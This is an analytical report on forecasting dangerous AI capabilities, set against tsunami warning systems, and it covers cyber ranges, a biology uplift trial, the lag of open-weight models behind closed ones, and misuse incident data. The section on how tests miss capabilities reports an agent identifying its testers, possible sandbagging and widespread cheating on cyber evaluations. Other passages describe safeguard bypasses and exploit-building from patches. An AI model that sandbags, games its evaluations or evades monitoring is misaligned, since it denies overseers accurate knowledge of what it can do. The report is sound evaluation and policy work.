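AISI's early ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated security controls but still had no people monitoring and responding. Thesis9 notes that the result therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

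Other differences from a real company made the test harder in some ways and easier in others. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder. The setup error made it easier by exposing internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach, so the models effectively began with a foothold, although they had no login details. In the next version, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold, so that it can test breaking in separately from attacking once inside.

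The absence of defenders looks like the most important omission, because the ability to stay hidden has improved less than the other skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on each skill separately. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent at simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51 to 52 per cent at evading detection.

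Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. AISI, however, thinks Zero Energy supports OpenAI's Critical rating. Both findings can be right if Zero Energy was hardened, but less so than Irregular's toughest targets. The disagreement matters because the Critical threshold requires hardened targets. The setup error leaves some doubt about how hardened Zero Energy was during the test.

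AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and that still seems correct for the models' ability to attack a network without live defenders.

### Biology: high scores and little practical help

In a cyber range, the model carries out the attack itself. A written biology test leaves out the person who, at least for now, usually has to do the work by hand.

By 2025, leading models had outscored human experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, including questions that virologists had written. This raised the worry that a novice with such a model could do work that used to take years of training. To test this, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

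The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

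The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) did so, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). This difference of one person is far from statistically significant.

This result does not prove that the models gave no help. With so few successes, the data fit anything from a cut of three quarters in the success rate to an increase of 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

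The less strict measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

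The gain was much larger when the whole task was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI access was about three and a half times as high as without it. An effect that large is outside the plausible range from the laboratory study. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the help on a computer does not carry over to laboratory work.

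Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that experts write the questions in most biology tests, in technical language, and novices, unlike experts, often can't spot a wrong answer or ask a better question. In one core task, the models frequently gave wrong answers, and the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. The second is that some of the skill is physical and easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

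The other explanation is that the participants used the models badly, in which case the trial underestimates what a more practised user could achieve. They had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive, which counts against this explanation, but they may not have used the models more skilfully.

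The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Both groups would probably succeed less often in a real project, and it is hard to say how that would affect the difference between their success rates.

The result also reflects the models available in mid-2025. Participants got GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

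### What forecasters expected of the trial

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median prediction for the share of each group in the study that would finish all three core tasks.

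| | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, which is true for the success rates. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would finish. But they also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and the factor of 1.3 implied by their medians is close to the trial's pooled estimate. Dividing one median by another is a crude way to recover what a group believed, so this is only a hint that the virologists understood the models' limits better than their ranking suggests.

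The ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 17 virologists and one trial. Parry and colleagues tested differences between groups and found none that reached the usual level of statistical significance, although the ranking held in more than three quarters of their resamplings of the data.

The trial's percentages are uncertain too. Five successes among 76 people in the internet group are consistent with a true rate of roughly 2 to 15 per cent, so the overall forecast of 12 per cent was reasonable. Four successes among 77 people in the AI group are consistent with roughly 1 to 13 per cent, well below the forecast of 27 per cent. The forecasters' main error was therefore to overestimate how much the AI models would help. They seem to have assumed that models with strong test scores would be as useful in the laboratory.

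After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. They had overestimated AI's effect before and may now be underestimating it. Parry and colleagues point out that models' test scores have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expected.

### How a test can miss a capability

In the biology trial, a test score overstated the model's practical help. Tests can also understate what a model can do, which is the more dangerous error for a warning system.

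A test can miss a capability because its token budget is too small. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million on its cyber ranges, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks under the limit, but solved it on every attempt when the limit was removed. Even with 100 million tokens, the models on AISI's ranges were still improving when the budget ran out.

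Weak prompts and tools have a similar effect. A model usually works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again. AISI uses a simple scaffold to measure time horizons and expects a better one would raise the scores. It also accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. An attacker with a specific target has a strong reason to make those improvements, and more time to make them than a tester with a few days before release.

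A test can also be too easy. The longest task in AISI's time-horizon suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. At that point the score stops rising, however much better the next model is. Japan's quick magnitude similarly stops rising for the largest earthquakes.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures. The agent was not necessarily hiding anything, but a model that can tell who is testing it could use that knowledge to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Cheating, by contrast, usually raises scores. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability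 evaluations, so testers have to review what a model did before trusting a success.

### How reliably testers detect the source event

These tests are fairly reliable at showing that a model has a capability, but weak at showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a network and testers rule out cheating, it can break into that kind of network, and no later result can change that. A failure shows only that the version tested did not succeed with the tools and budget it had.

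A capability test can also be quick. According to Constantin, AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days and ended on 13 November 2026, before the model's release. OpenAI published its own safety assessment, with the Critical rating, on 17 November, but the public did not see AISI's result until 1 December.

That speed depended on a developer giving the testers access. By then, AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on the Zero Energy range, so its results there couldn't show whether another company's model had reached the same level. Seismologists don't need anyone to give them access, and their instruments cover the whole planet.

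A capability also has no clear moment of onset. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved a cyber range that the first version could not, although Anthropic had not released a new model in between. Better scaffolds or bigger budgets can also raise a model's ability after testing. Estimates of how fast capabilities are improving change too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that its cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. The next two leading models exceeded both trends.

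Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how much help to a novice would count as meaningful in biology. Their estimate of a 1.4-fold gain could be a detection or a negative result, depending on the threshold.

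## How a dangerous capability spreads after release

Forecasting when a dangerous AI capability will cause harm means estimating two delays. The first is the time until people other than the developer get hold of a model with the capability, and the second is the time from then until some of them put it to harmful use. Researchers have measured the first delay for cyberattacks, but they disagree about the second.

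### How people get hold of a capability

A dangerous capability spreads fastest through paid access. Once a developer puts a closed model on sale, anyone with an account can use it the same day, within the limits of its safeguards. Some harmful users get past those limits or never run into them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

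Criminals can also use stolen accounts. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud logins to run closed models, apparently to resell the access while the account's owner paid the bill. A developer that notices can shut the account, so stolen access may not last long.

Selling access to a model also lets competitors copy it through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign developers of doing this without permission and claimed that the copies do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cyber skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. If he is right, selling access to a closed model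 may help an open-weight model match it sooner.

After an open-weight release, the developer cannot control who uses the model. The Beijing company Z.ai built several protections into GLM-5.3, its model of August 2026, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen report that critics say such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They published this through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex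 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Most attackers also need a scaffold that connects the model to hacking tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the risk comes increasingly from the whole system of model, scaffold and tools, and that testing models on their own significantly understates it. Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in selling cyber defence, but AISI's experience supports the point. Once a skilled person writes and shares a good scaffold, less skilled people can do more with the same model.

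### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI gave both kinds the same tests, matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the closest score, and counted the months between their release dates.

One test consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or attacking a website. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 typically need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, under the same token limit as in AISI's time-horizon tests. The other test is the set of cyber ranges, including The Last Ones.

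Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February at every level of difficulty, a lag of four months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched it with Opus 4.6. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI therefore puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

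DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, fits that figure less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, however, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at cyberattacks, so its lag there must have been more than seven months.

But V4-Pro is much cheaper. At list prices, a full run on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A run with a weaker model achieves less, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro was therefore about 45 times cheaper, for work within its ability, than Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. AISI ran the open-weight models through other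 providers, so the real costs may differ.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It trusts the results from the ranges less than those from the short tasks because there are fewer ranges, and because a model that gets stuck on one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The figures cover only cyberattacks. Two open-weight models are also a small sample for concluding that the gap has narrowed.

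A lag in months does not show how much stronger the closed models are. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles at a steady rate, then

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

AISI's latest doubling time for cyber tasks is 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months and AISI's estimate of the doubling time was eight months, which gives a ratio of 1.7 to 2.4. These ranges are similar, so the lag may have shortened only because closed models were improving faster, without open-weight models getting any closer to them in ability. This explanation assumes that progress really sped up. If the doubling time was already 4.7 months in 2025, the ratio then was 2.4 to 4.4, and open-weight models have since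 narrowed the gap in ability.

### When an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Adding AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months gives a date between early August and early November for an open-weight model of equal ability. AISI warned that the figure is not a forecast of when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, because it could not tell whether they would make as large a jump.

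UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The gap was starker on a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

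GLM-5.3 came much closer to matching Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of further safety testing, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It then released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The release came a little under five months after Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with similar capabilities had arrived.

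The simple forecast was right by that test. Other tests are less clear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before August is April, the month of Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That points to January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

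| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Over 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST's assessment | About 4 months | AsiaOne |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

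The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two to three months, and the forecast window was only three months wide, so whether the match came in August or later depends on which test is used. GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up at building attacks on single flaws, but probably not at running a whole operation. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer closed model, had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

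### Why there is no map of the route

In the 2025 Kamchatka tsunami, forecasters predicted the first arrival in Hawaii, after nearly six hours, to within seven minutes, an error of about 2 per cent. A lag of 4 to 7 months before a capability is matched is uncertain by 27 per cent on either side of its midpoint. Better testing could narrow that range somewhat, but forecasters would still have nothing comparable to the seabed maps used to predict tsunamis, because the date of a match depends on what people decide to do.

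Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models, and a matching model might then have had to come later, from another company. It could also have published the weights on 14 August. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted access like that for Mythos, so Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos seems to have influenced how a rival released a similar model. Governments can also change the timing, for example by acting against distillation or restricting what developers may publish.

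Developers can't fully predict their own models either. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios, yet the company writes on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its scores at exploiting flaws. AISI's July measurement of the best open-weight model was therefore out of date by the end of August.

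A model that people can download can become more dangerous after its release. Anyone with enough computing power and skill can train it further, combine it with other models or connect it to better tools.

Epoch AI finds that on general ability, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Several companies are competing to release strong open-weight models, so if one holds back, another may still release. The average is useful for planning, but the lag depends on competition and business strategy, which can both change within months.

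### How quickly people put a capability to use

The lag covers only the time until a capable model is available. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technology takes much longer to come into wide use, and that this delay limits its impact. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be similarly slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations must test it, train staff and satisfy regulators.

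Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. Most of them used it lightly, however, and AI assisted with only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the link and the sender.

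Critics reply that harmful uses avoid much of this friction. A bank that wants an AI agent to move customers' money needs it to be right nearly every time, and answers to regulators and courts when it is wrong. A criminal needs nobody's approval and often loses little when an attempt fails. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs on The Last Ones. That rate would be too low for the bank, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts at those odds would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, if the failures did not alert anyone.

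Some attackers have adopted AI quickly. Booz Allen cites a large spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which AI did nearly all the work. It also reports that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Both cases involved capable groups, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly ordinary criminals adopt AI.

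Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives some evidence on the other side. Earlier in October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he could see little change. After a run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, he still largely stood by his view on 30 October but was "nervous about it". He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker who finds a browser flaw, for instance, still has to get someone to visit a malicious website.

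Much of the disagreement is about which users matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is mostly about typical users, who could adopt a capability slowly even if a few hundred attackers start using it within weeks. If those few can reach many victims, as they can by attacking widely used software, slow average adoption gives little protection. It gives more protection when the harmful task has other obstacles, such as the hands-on laboratory work in Active Site's biology trial. The second delay is therefore likely to be much shorter for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, and a single estimate of how fast AI spreads would be misleading for at least one of them.

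### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She proposes using this time to prepare society for when the capability is common, rather than trying to keep it from spreading. As the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, more people can reach it, so a government would need increasingly intrusive controls to stop the spread.

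Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a trial of the idea. Through it, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out. That is a substantial result, but software stays vulnerable until somebody writes a fix and users install it. The time that counts is

useful buffer = lag − time to find the flaw − time to write and install the fix

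The last term can be a problem even for well-run software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes the code for some fixes to its Firefox browser before it ships them to users. The researchers had GLM-5.3 work out from these fixes which flaws they repaired, then build attacks on copies of Firefox that still lacked the fixes. The model succeeded against six recent releases. For about $1,000 of computing, it built a web page that could read the files of anyone who opened the page, even if they clicked nothing on it.

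Attackers can therefore learn from a published fix where to look, and a cheap model can now use that information before users are safe. The buffer works best if developers ship fixes as soon as they publish them and organisations install them at once. It works badly for equipment that owners seldom update, because they can easily take longer than the whole lag to install a fix.

The buffer also helps only the defenders who have access to the strongest models. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. An open-weight release gives those teams the same tool as everyone else, but attackers get it on the same day. Staged access that includes smaller teams would keep more of the buffer's value, though every additional user makes a leak or a stolen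 login more likely.

Defenders' time to prepare for an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra has already started. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 17 November 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model of equal ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

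## Measuring danger on its way: ocean sensors and AI incident data

Defenders benefit most from the months between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability if they can tell how far it has spread and how people are using it. Tsunami forecasters get comparable information about a wave from open-ocean sensors, which governments had to design, pay for and agree to share. Nobody has built such a network for AI, but companies, regulators and researchers collect several kinds of data that might provide some of the same information.

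### The network in the ocean

In 2015, nine countries were running 60 DART stations, at a cost of about $0.5 million per station, according to Bernard and Titov. The United States has the most. The National Data Buoy Center's *Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis (DART®) Description* lists six US stations in 2001 and 39 by March 2008. The US still had 39 in April 2026, with 32 in the Pacific and 7 in the Atlantic, according to the *2026 National Report* (2026) it submitted to ICG/CARIBE-EWS, the Caribbean's tsunami warning group. Civil Beat (2025) reports that UNESCO counted 50 stations in the Pacific alone in 2023, including 12 new ones between New Zealand and Samoa.

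The National Research Council's *Tsunami Warning and Preparedness* (2011) found that as many as 30 per cent of the American stations could be out of order at the same time.

A station measures seabed pressure every 15 seconds but normally reports only every six hours, sending one value for each 15 minutes. If its software detects a possible tsunami, it starts sending the 15-second readings, followed by one-minute averages. A warning centre can also switch a station into this mode by satellite before the wave arrives. The US then distributes the readings to other countries in real time, in a standard format. In 2011 the forecast for American coasts used data from three American stations and one Russian station.

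Sensors on a seabed cable can be placed much closer together than DART stations. Japan was installing a cabled system with 164 pressure sensors for about $500 million, or roughly $3 million per sensor, six times the price of a DART station. But one break in the cable can disable many sensors, whereas a failure at one DART station doesn't disable the others. Bernard and Titov also noted in 2015 that the four countries with cabled systems were not sharing the data globally.

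A cheaper option is to put sensors in the telecommunications cables that companies are laying anyway, at the repeaters that boost the signal every 60 to 120 kilometres. This may add 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a cable. Two projects are moving towards construction, one in Portugal with 20 sensor modules and one between New Caledonia and Vanuatu with 4. Warning centres already use data from instruments built for other purposes. After the 2004 tsunami, the CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests, agreed to share its data for tsunami warning.

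### The evacuation that Hawaii avoided

At 8:43 pm Hawaii time on 16 November 2003, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 struck off the Aleutians. A tsunami could have reached Kauai at 1:35 am. If the warning centres had judged it dangerous, officials would have sounded the sirens and evacuated the whole state's coasts that night, according to the Star-Bulletin's *Tsunami detectors work as advertised*. Data from two DART stations indicated that the wave would be harmless, and Hawaii did not evacuate. At Hilo the water rose and fell by about a foot, and the forecast matched the tide gauge readings through several waves.

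The state's economic department put the saving at $68 million in lost productivity, the Star-Advertiser reports. That figure is the cost of an evacuation, so it is the value of the sensors only if Hawaii would certainly have evacuated without them. Charles McCreery of the Honolulu warning centre said at the time that the buoy data had "confirmed the way we were leaning already", based on coastal gauges. A fairer estimate is

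expected saving = (chance of evacuating without the sensors) × $68 million

The first buoys had cost about $10 million to develop and install. They would have saved that much in a single night if the chance of an evacuation without them was at least 15 per cent.

Scientists disagree about how often the sensors have mattered since. NOAA's *Tsunamis* credits more accurate forecasts with sparing Hawaii at least three unnecessary evacuations, which would have cost about $200 million. The estimate comes from a paper co-written by Eddie Bernard, who spent years developing DART. Gerard Fryer, a geophysicist at the Honolulu centre, credited better seismology instead. He told the Star-Advertiser that DART data had not changed the centre's decision in any recent event. But he made an exception for earthquakes like Japan's in 2011, in which an unusually large slip near the seabed can raise a wave that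 seismic data would not reveal.

If Fryer is right, most of the network's value comes from a few rare events. That makes the network an easy target for budget cuts, because years can pass without its data changing a decision.

### Gaps and upkeep

Hawaii still has little warning data to its west. The only coastal gauges between the western Pacific and the main islands are at Midway and French Frigate Shoals, and a wave that reaches French Frigate Shoals is an hour or less from Kauai. Laura Kong, who directs the International Tsunami Information Center in Honolulu, told Civil Beat that this is too late to issue or adjust an evacuation plan. DART stations provide some of the missing data, but when the Kamchatka tsunami arrived in July 2025, the one off Kailua-Kona had been adrift since May. Civil Beat (2011) reported that two of the stations most important to Hawaii were also out of service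 in July 2011.

Storms damage the moorings, ships hit the buoys, fishing gear tangles around them and people vandalise them. Maintaining the 39 American stations cost about $11 million a year, or $280,000 each, when the Obama administration proposed cuts. At that rate, two years of upkeep cost more than a new station. NOAA told critics of the cuts that it needed the buoys only to confirm a tsunami, not to issue warnings, according to the Associated Press article *NOAA Says Cuts Won’t Affect Tsunami Alerts* (2012). A centre can issue the first warning without the buoys, but it needs measurements of the water to cancel an alert safely.

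Spare stations help if they fail independently. If each is out 30 per cent of the time, three neighbouring stations would all be out less than 3 per cent of the time. But a shared fault can stop them together. In March 2021 the whole American network was down for a week, according to *Critical Tsunami Warning System Inoperative for Days* (2021) by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees. PEER also said that NOAA had told its scientists to avoid discussing the outage on social media.

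Other parts of the system can stop working when a small grant ends or a building floods. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands Answers After NOAA Cancels Funding for Real-Time Tsunami Alerts* reports that the Alaska Earthquake Center stopped sending real-time seismic data for tsunami warnings after NOAA declined to renew a grant of about $300,000. NOAA has also ended its funding for ten sea-level stations that the University of Hawaii runs in and around the Caribbean. In January 2026 a burst pipe flooded the Honolulu warning centre and started a small transformer fire. The Alaskan centre took over for 11 days, and further outages followed until March, according to Weinstein's *Tsunami Service Provider Report* (2026).

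In 2024 the US government also set aside $30 million to replace old buoys by 2028. The latest buoys can filter out an earthquake's shaking, so they can sit closer to the fault and detect a tsunami within tens of minutes, instead of about an hour with older ones. NOAA still has to update the software and move the stations to get this faster detection.

Many of the features that make the network useful would also help with other dangers. The sensors measure the wave itself, so they can correct a bad estimate based on the earthquake. They lie far enough from the coast to leave time for a response. Because the instruments follow one standard and countries share the readings, a small country can use a network it could not afford alone. These benefits depend on someone paying for repairs in years without a tsunami.

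### What people already record about AI

Five kinds of data record what people do with AI models or the harm that follows, but none has all the features of the ocean network.

| Data | What it counts | Who sees it | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' usage data and threat reports | Requests and accounts that look harmful | The developer; the public sees selected cases | Minutes to days inside the company, weeks or months outside | Disguised requests, other companies' models, private copies of open-weight models |
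| Incident databases | Harms and near misses that somebody has made public | Anyone | Days to months | Whatever victims and companies keep quiet |
| Incident reports required by law | Serious events that a developer knows about | A regulator | Days to weeks after discovery | Events the developer never learns of |
| Breach notifications | Break-ins that expose personal data | A regulator, often the people affected | Days to weeks after discovery | Failed attacks, attacks on other targets, the attacker's tools |
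| Surveys and field studies | Use or harm in a chosen group | Researchers, later the public | Months to years | Sudden changes and rare events |

Developers' usage data are the closest AI equivalent to an ocean sensor. The developer of a closed model can spot an attack while someone is preparing it, before there is a victim. In the spying campaign that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025, the company could see which organisations the attackers were targeting, about thirty in all. It published its account in mid-November. The two months in between gave Anthropic time to investigate, close the accounts and notify victims, but defenders elsewhere could learn little from the case until it was over.

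Threat reports are also a poor basis for counting misuse. Each company picks which cases to publish, and companies may define misuse differently, so nobody can add their figures together or compare them from year to year. Outsiders would need the number of harmful accounts found each month, under a fixed definition, and the total number of accounts searched.

Incident databases are public, but most of their entries begin as news stories, so a rise in the count may mean more harm or more journalists writing about AI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that misuse incidents "have grown precipitously", particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. Misuse incidents are probably increasing, since that fits what cyber agencies report, but the size of the increase is harder to know without a measure of how many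 incidents go unrecorded.

The law can fill some of these gaps. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These reports go to someone other than the developer and follow a common definition within each jurisdiction. But developers can report only the incidents they discover, and an event may not look serious until long after the first sign of trouble. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research priority.

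### Japan's breach reports

Breach notifications come from victims, so they do not depend on which model an attacker used. Privacy regulators have collected them for years for reasons unrelated to AI. In autumn 2026, Japan's figures showed how much this data can reveal.

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) lists 303 reports for all of September, 2,094 from April to mid-October, and 1,256 for the entire previous fiscal year. The total for April to August was therefore 961.

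| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's and 15 times that of the year before. At September's rate, 16 days would have brought about 160 reports, some 670 fewer than were received. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The signal also came fairly quickly, with the figures public by 31 October. The day before, the government had promised a package of emergency countermeasures.

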